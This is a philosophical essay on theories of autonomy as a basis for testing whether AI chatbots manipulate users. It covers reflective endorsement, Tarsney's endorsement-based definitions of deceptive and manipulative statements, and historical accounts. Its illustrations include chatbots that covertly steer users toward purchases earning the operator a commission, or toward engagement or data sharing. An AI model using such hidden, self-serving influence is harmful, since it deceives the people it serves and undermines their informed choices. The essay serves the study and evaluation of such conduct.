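# Theories of Autonomy and Tests for Manipulative AI Influence

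## What a test for manipulation must do

To manipulate people is to change what they believe, want or do without using force or honest argument. Guilt trips, insincere flattery and lies are everyday examples. Philosophers wrote little about manipulation until recently, and much of the current interest comes from online advertising aimed at individuals and, now, from chatbots built on large language models, which people consult about money, health and politics. Developers and regulators want to be able to tell when a chatbot has manipulated someone rather than persuaded them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's manipulation tests for its Gemini models, and the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative practices. Both efforts need a test, meaning a procedure that someone can carry out on a real system and that ends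 in a verdict. Theories of personal autonomy are an obvious place to look for one, because manipulators are often accused of taking decisions away from the people entitled to make them.

A woman who sleeps badly asks a chatbot whether a herbal supplement is worth trying. She starts the conversation thinking supplements are a waste of money and ends it by ordering three months' supply of a brand the chatbot recommended. The company that runs the chatbot earns a commission on the sale, which the chatbot never mentioned.

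To judge whether the chatbot manipulated her, it would help to know whether it gave her evidence that bears on her sleep, whether it kept pushing after she said no, and whether she would still want the pills once she learned of the commission. These are different kinds of evidence, and they may conflict. Her change of mind doesn't show that it manipulated her, because a good pharmacist might have changed it too. The commission is a reason for suspicion, but people on commission sometimes give sound advice. Checking each sentence for truth would help less. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that someone who wants to keep another person off a plane can do it by talking about real recent crashes.

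Researchers already stage conversations of this sort. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports on 1,035 people in the US and UK who brought everyday questions to an assistant. Some assistants supported the user's wellbeing, while others steered the user towards a hidden aim that benefited the system's owner, such as a sale, more time spent in the app, or personal data. Of the participants, 72% used AI frequently or daily.

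### Autonomy, persuasion and coercion

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own beliefs, values and choices. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides it into authenticity and agency. A person has authenticity when her beliefs and values are not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. She has agency when she can act on those beliefs and values and has meaningful options to choose from. The woman with the supplement kept all her options, so if her autonomy was harmed, the harm was to her authenticity. But a tester can't use Prunkl's definition to decide whether her new belief is authentic, because the definition already mentions manipulation. The tester needs an independent account of what makes a belief a person's own, which theories of autonomy try to provide.

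Rational agency, the capacity to form beliefs and make choices in response to reasons, is narrower than autonomy and can work perfectly while autonomy suffers. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of someone who gets a partner to clean the house by lying about a visit from a mother. The partner draws a sensible conclusion from a false belief, but is carrying out somebody else's plan.

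Susser and colleagues also give usable definitions of persuasion and coercion, the two kinds of influence closest to manipulation. Persuasion means offering reasons that a person can evaluate. Coercion means constraining a person's options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. A robbery victim who hands over his wallet is reasoning well, because the robber has left him no better option. Manipulation is influence that works by evading, misusing or wearing down a person's judgment, and that is neither coercion nor honest persuasion. This definition is deliberately loose because philosophers dispute the exact one.

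Researchers use "persuasion" and "manipulation" differently. Akbulut and colleagues call every attempt to change a belief or behaviour "persuasion", and treat manipulation as the harmful subset. Here, "persuasion" means only what they call "rational persuasion". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. The review also covers kinds of persuasion that some would call neutral or even beneficial, because it remains difficult to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

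### Four definitions and their counterexamples

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation under three headings: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. The view that manipulation is covert influence began as a version of the bypassing idea but is now influential enough to need its own treatment.

Bypassing means changing what someone thinks or does without engaging their ability to weigh reasons. The usual example is a subliminal message to drink Coke, supposing such messages worked as people imagine. The term remains popular with people who build and test AI systems. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes manipulation as often using emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to get around deliberation.

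However, asking whether an influence bypasses reason is a bad test for manipulation on any reading. On a strict reading, an influence bypasses reason only if it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation, and hardly any influence does that. The target of a guilt trip still deliberates. She weighs her guilt and her friend's disappointment against what she wanted to do, and gives in. The parent of a nagging child does much the same. Anyone applying the strict test would have to clear a chatbot that told the sleepless woman, each time she hesitated, that she obviously didn't care about her health.

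If the tester adopts a looser reading, on which any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, then graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking fail the test whenever they tell smokers nothing new. Asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour also fails, as does dressing up for a job interview. The tester could fix this by counting fitting emotions as rational, which seems right, since fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer. But the tester would then have to decide which emotional appeals are fitting and which are manipulative, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, that is close to the question the test was supposed to answer.

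Some manipulators also use their target's reasoning. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, retell Moti Gorin's example of a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. This is a weaker counterexample than the guilt trip, because the voters end up with good reasons for their beliefs and one may doubt that she manipulated them. Still, it has helped move several philosophers, including Gorin, towards the view that manipulation damages a person's response to reasons or fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses their reasoning. These philosophers must then say which reasons they mean, since what is prudent, what is moral and what seems sensible to the person at the time can all differ.

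Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits their vulnerabilities. Influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. In one of their hypothetical examples, a psychiatrist advertises to people with suspected depression only at the hours when they feel worst. These people can see the advertisements but are unaware of how they are timed.

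The standard counterexamples are guilt trips and nagging. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Anne Barnhill, whom Jongepier and Klenk cite, notes that a person can see clearly that someone is trying to make her feel guilty, and still feel guilty and act on it. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the covert kind, and that once people notice an influence they can take it into account. That reply may hold for a clumsy seducer, but it doesn't work for the teenager, who never tried to hide anything and may get the phone anyway.

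Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may be mistaken about how a system influences them, and that merely asking whether it changed their behaviour can lead them to say yes. Under a broad definition, nearly every AI system is covert, because not even its designers fully understand it.

Trickery accounts broaden the idea of deception to explain manipulation. Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case, because he fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy. The account also covers many guilt trips, since the guilt is often excessive. It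 has more difficulty with emotional blackmail, because a man who truthfully says he will sulk if his friend goes out without him hasn't tricked anyone.

A test based on a trickery account must also settle by whose standard a mental state counts as faulty. Some philosophers use the manipulator's own standard, so the tester must find out what the manipulator believed. Others use an objective standard, which requires the tester to judge which desires and emotions are appropriate.

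The pressure account fits emotional blackmail best. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 history of informed consent, describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it to keep the doctor's goodwill. On the pressure account, the doctor manipulates the patient by applying pressure that stops short of coercion. Cases of pure misdirection, such as Iago's deception of Othello, are counterexamples because the target feels no pressure. Most defenders of the account accept this and claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

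An obvious response is to join the accounts with an "or", as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 with a definition that covered both deception and playing on a person's weaknesses. The combined definition fits more cases but explains less. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post, adds the practical objection that a long list of marks of manipulation can leave designers with conflicting requirements, for example when being open about an influence conflicts with preventing harm. Noggle has more recently proposed that all manipulation induces mistakes, and that pressure induces the particular mistake of acting against one's own better judgment. Other philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, think that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

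That last possibility would not prevent testing. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly what makes something a mountain. A test can start from cases that nearly everyone classifies the same way and leave some borderline cases open.

### Influence without a manipulator

Most accounts assume that manipulators have intentions. Marcia Baron illustrates this with an odd apology, in which someone says sorry for manipulating a friend and adds that they never realised they were doing it. Even so, Baron requires only that the manipulator aim to get their way and be reckless about how, and she allows that they may be unaware of it.

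It is hard to find even that much with machines. Cardiff University's example is the automated A/B test, in which software shows two versions of a web page to random groups of visitors and keeps whichever works better. A designer who only wants a "good" page can end up with one that exploits visitors without anyone choosing to. Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Carroll and colleagues explain that a model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating its training text. It can also learn it from training that rewards human approval, if manipulative answers win approval.

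Carroll and colleagues review definitions of intent that might let a tester establish that a model intends something. Under Hal Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it had alternative actions, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Checking foresight and benefit generally requires knowing the system's model of the world and its objective, which are often implicit in a language model. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues define intent by the reasons for which a system chooses its actions, but they too call the ascription of intent to AI contentious and say that no theory of it has won general acceptance. A regulator whose test depended on intention would have to settle this dispute before judging any chatbot.

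Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Jessica Pepp and colleagues develop the view that manipulation needs no intention at all, though they acknowledge that accidental influence poses a difficulty for it. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they describe a man called Daniel in whom another person accidentally sets off a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early days of an old relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, yet that person hasn't manipulated him. Another option is to insist on intention and conclude that machines never manipulate, but then the visitors to the exploitative web page can't complain of being manipulated. A compromise reserves the full sense of the word for intentional cases and says that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or exert what Sven Nyholm calls "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk replaces intention with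 carelessness, so that a manipulator doesn't care whether the method of influence shows the target any reasons. One can also trace the fault back to a designer who took too little care to keep the system from manipulating people.

Appealing to the designer's care helps assign blame, since a court can read a company's emails. It doesn't supply a test, because it presupposes that someone can already recognise manipulative output. A tester loses less than it might seem by giving up intention. Jongepier and Klenk note that any intention requirement for manipulation presumably applies to coercion too, so intention does little to tell the two apart. It does exclude accidents like Daniel's, but a tester can rule those out by running the same conversation with the same model a thousand times, since an effect that keeps recurring is not an accident, whether or not the model intended it.

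### Five criteria of workability

These difficulties suggest what to demand of a test. A workable test meets five conditions.

1. It rests on evidence that someone can collect. Transcripts, ratings before and after a conversation, and follow-up interviews all qualify. Behaviour alone will not be enough if Prunkl is right that one must also find out whether users endorse their decisions on reflection. Access matters as well: Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely study commercial recommendation systems, and that the companies which can study them have reason to keep bad results quiet.

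2. It separates clear cases. Iago's insinuations, a guilt trip and a working subliminal command should fail; an honest argument, a nutrition label and a graphic health warning should pass. Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation, and that proposal breaks down here. Carroll and colleagues object that software which picks the order of maths exercises exists to change what students believe. A test may stay undecided about a surgeon who speaks of a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate, because philosophers are undecided too.

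3. It does not require reading the machine's mind. The verdict should follow from what the system did, how regularly it does it, and what happened to the person.

4. It does not impose the tester's own values. Someone who thinks supplements are nonsense will be inclined to see manipulation in any conversation that ends with a purchase. Sarah Skwire made this charge against the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. In her view they inferred manipulation from choices they thought irrational, and so showed contempt for people poorer than themselves. Politics makes the problem worse, since any tester who must say which changes of opinion are harmful will have opinions of their own.

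5. It is affordable and hard to game. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants to assess one model, which few organisations could repeat for every release. Automated benchmarks cost far less, but they contain no human being whose mind might change. Gaming is a risk because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. If a test merely counted guilt-inducing phrases, a developer could train a model to avoid those phrases and get one that makes people feel guilty in other words.

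Four families of theory can inform a test for manipulation. According to reflective-endorsement theories, a choice is a person's own if she would endorse it after thinking it over. In historical theories, autonomy depends on how she came to hold a belief or value, and whether she would reject it if she learned how. In relational theories, it depends on her standing with others, including whether she can question, refuse and leave whoever is influencing her. Under reasons accounts, which rival the other three, the test is whether the influence itself worked through considerations that really bear on the belief or choice.

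## Reflective endorsement: what a person would stand behind

A smoker who is trying to quit may light a cigarette while wishing she didn't want it. Nobody is forcing her and she is doing what she wants, but she doesn't seem to be governing herself. Reflective-endorsement theories hold that people are autonomous to the extent that they act on motives they endorse, so the smoker is less autonomous because she doesn't endorse her craving. On these theories, a chatbot would undermine a user's autonomy by leading her to believe or do something she would reject on reflection.

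### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave this view its best-known form in a 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire to want the drug, but he lacks a second-order volition, Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

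Frankfurt then compares addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but the desire he wants to act on is the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He couldn't abstain if he tried, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. A "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants his craving to move him.

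The main argument for the view is that it explains how people can act on their own desires, with nobody interfering, and still fail to govern themselves. A theory that equates freedom with doing what one wants can't distinguish the unwilling addict from the willing one. Frankfurt adds that a theory of free will should explain why anyone would want free will and why people don't attribute it to animals. His theory does both, since the unwilling addict lacks something worth having, and animals have no preference about which of their desires they act on. He contrasts it with Roderick Chisholm's view that a free agent starts a chain of events which nothing else caused. Frankfurt objects that, on Chisholm's view, a rabbit moving its leg might be just as free as a person, and that it is unclear why anyone should care whether their actions begin this way.

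Buss and Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), explain the intuition behind reflective endorsement in terms of authority. If someone repudiates a motive even as she acts on it, its power over her doesn't come from her, but if she endorses it, she acts with her own permission. They also note that on a strict version of the view, it doesn't matter where the endorsing attitudes came from, or whether they are rational or well informed. This causes most of the view's problems, but it should also appeal to a tester who wants to avoid imposing values on other people, because the willing addict counts as autonomous whatever the tester thinks of drugs.

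### Why should a second-order desire speak for the person?

Watson objects that second-order desires are just more desires. Someone might be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings, in which case they only add to the number of competing desires. If a third-order desire has to settle the conflict, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

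Frankfurt anticipated this problem and replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has already decided that no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary, since refusing to consider still higher-order desires doesn't show why the desire one stopped at has any authority. And if decisive commitment is what matters, a person could commit directly to a course of action, which would make the hierarchy of desires unnecessary.

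Watson's own theory replaces the hierarchy with a distinction between desiring and valuing. He describes a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She desires to do it, but she doesn't value it at all. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. A person acts unfreely when something other than these values moves her. Watson thinks that values have an authority which mere desires lack, because people can disown one of their values only by relying on others, and someone who disowned all of them at once would have no point of view left to judge from.

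Watson also observes that a desire can affect a person's judgement for as long as it lasts, so that she sincerely calls its object worthwhile and regrets it afterwards. A questionnaire given right after a conversation with a chatbot may therefore record the chatbot's influence instead of her considered view of it.

Michael Bratman proposed in *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996) that to identify with a desire is to decide to treat it as a reason, and then to do so when reasoning and planning. In his more developed theory, which De Mello Ribeiro (2022) discusses in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, the key attitudes are "self-governing policies", higher-order commitments that hold over time and have to be consistent. A man might have a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge when he deals with his ex-wife. The policy has authority because it helps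 organise his life over the years, which a passing second-order desire doesn't do. Policies are also useful for testing, because people can often state them before a conversation begins, and a tester can then see whether the chatbot got them to act against one.

These replies have not ended the argument. Sarah Buss argues that endorsement theories in general face a vicious regress, and *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin 2014) defends Watson's version against her. John Christman objects that identifying with a trait means either merely acknowledging it, which is too little, or wholeheartedly approving of it, which is too much to ask of ordinary people. Quante (2012) replies in *Autonomous by default* that Frankfurt's strongest wording was meant to stop the regress, not to describe everyday autonomy.

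A tester may not need to settle this. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, a person can stop reflecting without being arbitrary when they judge that further reflection would confirm their decision. Testers can check that judgement by giving people another day and more to read, then seeing whether their answers change.

### Manufactured endorsement

Someone who can change what a person wants may also be able to change what she wants to want. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions. Their rulers condition them to like their lives, so they might pass Frankfurt's test easily. Watson admits the objection applies equally to his own theory, since conditioning can instil values as well as desires.

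Frankfurt is willing to accept the result. In a note, he considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and says that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. This is a reasonable claim about responsibility. But the addict can be responsible for taking the drug even if the other person seriously wronged him by addicting him, and a test for manipulation is supposed to detect that wrong.

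Gerald Dworkin tries to exclude such cases. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he argues that a person is autonomous when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and the process of identifying meets certain procedural constraints, a requirement known as procedural independence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement rules out manipulation, coercion, unacceptable social conditioning and obstacles such as psychological disturbance. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) also treats it as a different answer to the regress. Frankfurt and Bratman look for the right structure among a person's attitudes, whereas Dworkin looks at how she arrived at them.

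The requirement of procedural independence deals with the *Brave New World* case, but it doesn't help much in a test for manipulation because it already mentions manipulation. Prunkl's definition of authenticity has the same defect. A tester needs a version of the requirement that doesn't mention manipulation.

One candidate is openness to evidence. Niker, Felsen and colleagues, in *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, borrow the example of Pat, a 70-year-old who is convinced that children flourish only if their parents are married. His son has never married, and Pat's grandchildren are thriving in a stable home, but Pat can't bring himself to reconsider. His attitudes are consistent, he stands behind them, and he acquired them decades ago without improper interference. Niker and colleagues conclude that he still lacks autonomy with respect to this belief, because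 he doesn't revise it when his experience counts against it. Stubbornness may not make the belief any less Pat's own, but the example suggests a useful test, in which people are shown the evidence and asked which of their endorsements they still hold.

Frankfurt's theory is about desires, but chatbots also change beliefs. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* criticises the higher-order approach for not extending to beliefs as it should. For example, wanting to believe that one's investments are safe does nothing to make the belief one's own in any sense that matters. The test seems to be whether one would still hold it after looking at the accounts.

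### Tarsney's definitions

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Christian Tarsney (2024) turns the idea of informed endorsement into definitions that someone could apply to a chatbot. He draws on "ideal advisor" theories in ethics, which hold that what a person ought to do depends on what an idealised version of herself would advise. His standard, like Frankfurt's, is the person's own endorsement, though he does not build on Frankfurt's work.

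Tarsney wants stricter standards for AI than for people. People tolerate a car maker that advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. They have learned to expect this from advertisers, and humans are similar enough in ability that nobody can take too much advantage of the tactic. AI systems can produce similarly misleading material in enormous quantities without stating a falsehood, tailor it to each reader, and perhaps become much better at it than any human.

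Tarsney's standard depends on what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question or choice if someone has presented her with all the available relevant information and she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the question or choice is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that she draws the right conclusions from what she reads, that she reasons well, or that her time is unlimited. He keeps the standard modest so that researchers can put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they think. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational and fully informed version of someone would believe, and a regulator who had to guess might well substitute their own opinions.

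He then defines two kinds of misleading statement, where a "statement" can be a text of any length.

- A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to shift the listener's beliefs on that question further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is manipulative about a choice if it tends to shift her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions.

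The informed version of a person "endorses" something if she judges it appropriate for that person's actual situation, even if she would not do it herself. Someone who has already read everything about mortgages has no reason to read more, but she might well advise her uninformed self to read more before signing.

Tarsney leaves the machine's beliefs and intentions out of both definitions, partly because people dispute whether language models have any. He adds that a human's intentions often can't be used instead, because a political campaign could send thousands of AI-written messages without anyone on its staff knowing that some were misleading. His most important reason is that the tests exist to protect people from bad effects. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He accepts that internal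 states might help predict how widely a system will mislead people, but they don't determine whether a given statement is misleading.

Tarsney gives two reasons for basing the standard on what the listener would endorse rather than on what is true or good for her. First, he argues, an objective standard would allow an AI system to hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or to exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get them to the gym. Most people would call the first deceptive and the second manipulative. Second, someone would have to decide which beliefs are justified and which choices are good, and Tarsney thinks the systems would in practice promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

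The resulting endorsement test is to find out what people would endorse with full information and time to reflect, then check whether the influence moved them towards or away from it.

### The arithmetic of a misleading message

Suppose a man initially assigns a probability of 0.40 to the claim that a heat pump would cut his heating bills. In semi-ideal conditions, he would endorse a probability of 0.60. A chatbot tells him about the savings, and he raises his probability to 0.90.

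His error was 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 before the conversation and 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 afterwards. The message moved him in the right direction but too far, so it counts as deceptive under Tarsney's definition, assuming it tends to have this effect. In general, if he starts at *p* and would endorse a higher probability *q*, a message misleads him if it takes him below *p* or above 2*q* − *p*. Here the upper limit is 0.80, so the chatbot could have made him somewhat overconfident without the message counting as deceptive.

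Subtraction is the simplest measure, but for more complicated questions Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The divergence of the man's estimate from the informed view rises from about 0.08 to 0.31, so the verdict is the same. But a message that left him at 0.79 would pass by subtraction and fail by divergence, so a tester should choose the measure before seeing the results.

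The rule for choices is weaker. It is unclear how far apart two choices are, so Tarsney uses only their ranking. Suppose the man would have kept his old boiler if the chatbot had said nothing. The chatbot's statement is manipulative if it tends to make him choose something he would regard, from a semi-ideal vantage point, as worse for him than keeping the boiler.

This rule doesn't depend on how much worse the choice is, so a slightly inferior thermostat and a ruinous loan both fail. It also doesn't require the chatbot to lead anyone to the best option. Suppose that with full information the man would rank a modest heat pump first, an expensive one second and the old boiler last. A chatbot that earns commission could steer him to the expensive pump and pass, because he would still rank it above the boiler. If the man's inflated estimate of 0.90 leads him to buy the modest pump, but he would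 still have endorsed that purchase at 0.60, the chatbot's statement was deceptive about his bills but not manipulative about the purchase.

### Measuring endorsement, and automating it

Tarsney describes a direct way to evaluate an AI system. Researchers would compare people's beliefs and choices at baseline and after exposure to the system's output with those they endorse in the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. They would repeat this for many people and a wide range of questions. To test for misuse, they could focus on prompts that tell the system to deceive, or that ask it to persuade and don't discourage deception. Evaluators could then publish trustworthiness scores, developers could train models to mislead less, and regulators could ban the worst ones.

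If the same people take part in all three stages of the comparison, the conversation with the chatbot may affect how they read the evidence afterwards, and so bias the standard researchers use to judge the chatbot's influence. Using a separate group for informed reflection avoids this, but then researchers learn only what similar people would endorse, not what a particular participant would. That may be close enough for the heat pump decision, but for a decision about religion or having children, averages could hide that a chatbot moved half the participants towards their own informed view and the other half away from theirs.

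Tarsney himself calls this sort of evaluation "not remotely realistic to do at scale", since even one model would take thousands of hours of human work. The number of models is the bigger obstacle. Companies and political campaigns can cheaply adapt a model to their own purposes, and an adapted version may mislead people even if the original doesn't. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies show that a large developer can run experiments of this size, but nobody could run them on every campaign's private version.

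He therefore proposes to hand much of the work to "defensive systems", AI systems that detect misleading statements by other AI systems and give users the missing context. For example, a browser extension might add a note to the heat pump advice that savings depend heavily on insulation. Defensive systems could also detect when a model or company regularly misleads people, and warn users. To train a defensive system, developers would collect data on what people conclude after sustained inquiry, and reward the system for comments that lead readers to the same conclusions. This is expensive, but they would need to do it only about once per generation of AI systems. Alternatively, human evaluators could investigate a topic themselves and then score the system's comments for helpfulness.

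Tarsney would support these systems with "extreme transparency", rules requiring AI-generated content to identify the exact model, the prompt and the full unedited output. He describes the approach as minimal paternalism because it answers misleading speech with more speech and bans very little. He would make defensive systems compulsory only with strong assurances that their training was politically neutral, for example because the human feedback came from a random sample of the population.

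A defensive system can only predict what people would endorse, though, and its predictions may be worst on new or divisive topics, where developers have the least data on informed reflection. Someone also has to test the defensive system for manipulation. Tarsney is optimistic mainly because he thinks it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it, since a liar has to keep the story consistent and hope that the listener doesn't come across a fact that contradicts it. As evidence, he observes that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets. This is rather weak evidence, because a scammer whose messages cost almost nothing can make a living from that fraction. Tarsney grants that the defensive system's advantage isn't absolute, and that a dangerous system might need to succeed only once or twice.

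### Honest mistakes

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that Tarsney's definition confuses deception with error. In one of his examples, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, and she convinces John that it is Tuesday when it is Monday. In another, a language model tells a user that a seahorse emoji exists, a false claim it picked up from internet forums, and links to one of those forums. Tarsney's definition counts both statements as deceptive because each moves someone away from the belief they would endorse with full information, but neither Mary nor the model seems to be deceiving anyone.

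Thormann is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, though he acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements and not deception in general. For someone whose job is to protect users, it is an advantage that the test catches confident errors. Thormann objects that it also catches flattery that merely reflects a model's training, but for them that is hardly a drawback. A developer, however, needs to know whether to fix a model's knowledge or its incentives, and can't tell which from the endorsement test alone. Tarsney's umbrella term, "misleading", is a better description of what the test detects than "deceptive" or "manipulative".

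### Who arranges the information?

No one can read all the publicly available information about even a narrow topic such as heat pumps, so somebody has to select, order and word it. Each of these decisions may affect what people conclude. Tarsney doesn't assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well, so any biases they have will still affect their judgments. For instance, a surgeon's choice between quoting survival rates and death rates could change whether a patient endorses an operation.

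Small effects of this kind can reverse the verdict on whether a chatbot misled someone. The chatbot that raised the man's estimate from 0.40 to 0.90 misled him only if his informed view would be below 0.65, the midpoint. Suppose he would settle at 0.60 if he read about installation costs first, and at 0.70 if he read about fuel savings first. The chatbot misled him if we take 0.60 as his informed view, but brought him closer to that view if we take 0.70.

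The best response is to treat the informed view as a range. Researchers can randomise the order and wording, let people with opposing views choose some of the material, and record how much the answers vary. If every version of informed reflection puts the man below 0.65, the verdict is secure. If only some do, the tester should not give one. The test will therefore probably work better for questions about household heating than for questions about abortion, where people disagree even about which information is relevant. It will still detect a chatbot that drives people to conclusions far outside the range.

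Better information also doesn't correct an endorsement that the influence itself produced. If a year of using a companion app has led a user to value the app above her friends, she will judge all the evidence by those values and may well endorse staying home instead of seeing them. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording what people care about before they first use a system. This works for a single-conversation experiment, but by the time anyone worries about the companion app, its user's earlier values may be hard to establish.

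### Bad methods that lead to endorsed results

Tarsney deliberately bases the endorsement test only on whether people arrive at beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection, not on how they get there. He considers a definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues on which an AI system manipulates people if it gets a response that benefits the system by bypassing their deliberation, tricking them or pressuring them. He replies that an adviser would also "bypass" people's deliberation if it were so trustworthy that they followed its advice without deliberating, or if it used their intuitions to lead them to wise choices.

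But then a subliminal command to see a dentist passes the test if the listener would endorse going. So does a chatbot that shames a smoker into quitting. Tarsney uses a vaccine example to criticize objective standards, but his own standard doesn't exclude the case either, at least on the question of whether the vaccine is safe. Suppose a woman would conclude in semi-ideal conditions that it is. A system that hides the side effects from her moves her towards that belief, so by his standard its statement isn't deceptive on that question.

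One reply is to apply the definition to every question that a message affects. If the system tells the woman that the vaccine has no side effects, it moves her away from the truth about side effects, so its statement is deceptive on that question. The same goes for exaggerated claims about exercise. This reply handles most lies told for someone's own good, but not the case of the shamed smoker, who may not have acquired any false beliefs.

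A better reply relies on the word "tends". A chatbot that can shame people into quitting smoking can probably shame them into buying things too. If researchers test the same model on many choices, including some where its owner's interests conflict with the user's, a method that works regardless of the merits will eventually lead people to choices they would reject. An outcome test can therefore reveal bad methods over a large sample that it would miss in any one conversation. It would still miss a model that uses shame only when the user would be better off, but Tarsney could reasonably say that such a model isn't the danger he set out to guard against.

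With full information and plenty of time to reflect, the smoker may be glad he quit and still resent how the chatbot got him to do it.

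## Historical accounts: how a person came to hold a view

Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* retells a case that Alfred Mele published in 1995 about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann devotes herself to philosophy and has given up other interests to work longer hours. Beth used to value a rounded life and limited the time she spent on work. Her dean wanted her to be more like Ann, so he had someone covertly alter her brain. As a result, Beth now shares Ann's values and has happily dropped her old interests.

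Beth seems to have lost some of her autonomy, while Ann has lost none. But a theory that considers only people's present attitudes can't distinguish the two women, because Beth now endorses whatever Ann endorses. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) concludes that a theory of autonomy must also consider how people came to have their attitudes. Philosophers call such theories historical.

The endorsement test also has trouble with Beth's case. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions give a person all the relevant information that is publicly available, so they would not reveal the Dean's operation, which is secret. A company's instructions to its chatbot are usually secret too.

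Harry Frankfurt, whose theory appeals to second-order desires, denies that this history matters. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as saying of someone who wholeheartedly acts on a desire that "it really does not matter how he got that way". Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends a similar view using another of Mele's stories, in which manipulation gives Beth the values of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that it is reasonable to blame Beth if she then hurts someone out of malice. But Frankfurt and Talbert are discussing moral responsibility, and Beth can be responsible for her actions and still have been wronged, like the addict whom someone else deliberately addicted.

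Other philosophers look for a difference in the women's present abilities. David Shoemaker suggests that people under mind control can't reflect critically on their implanted attitudes. Weimer replies that the manipulator could leave this ability intact and make the new values so central to Beth that she uses them to judge everything else about herself and rarely thinks to judge the values themselves.

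### Mele's solution

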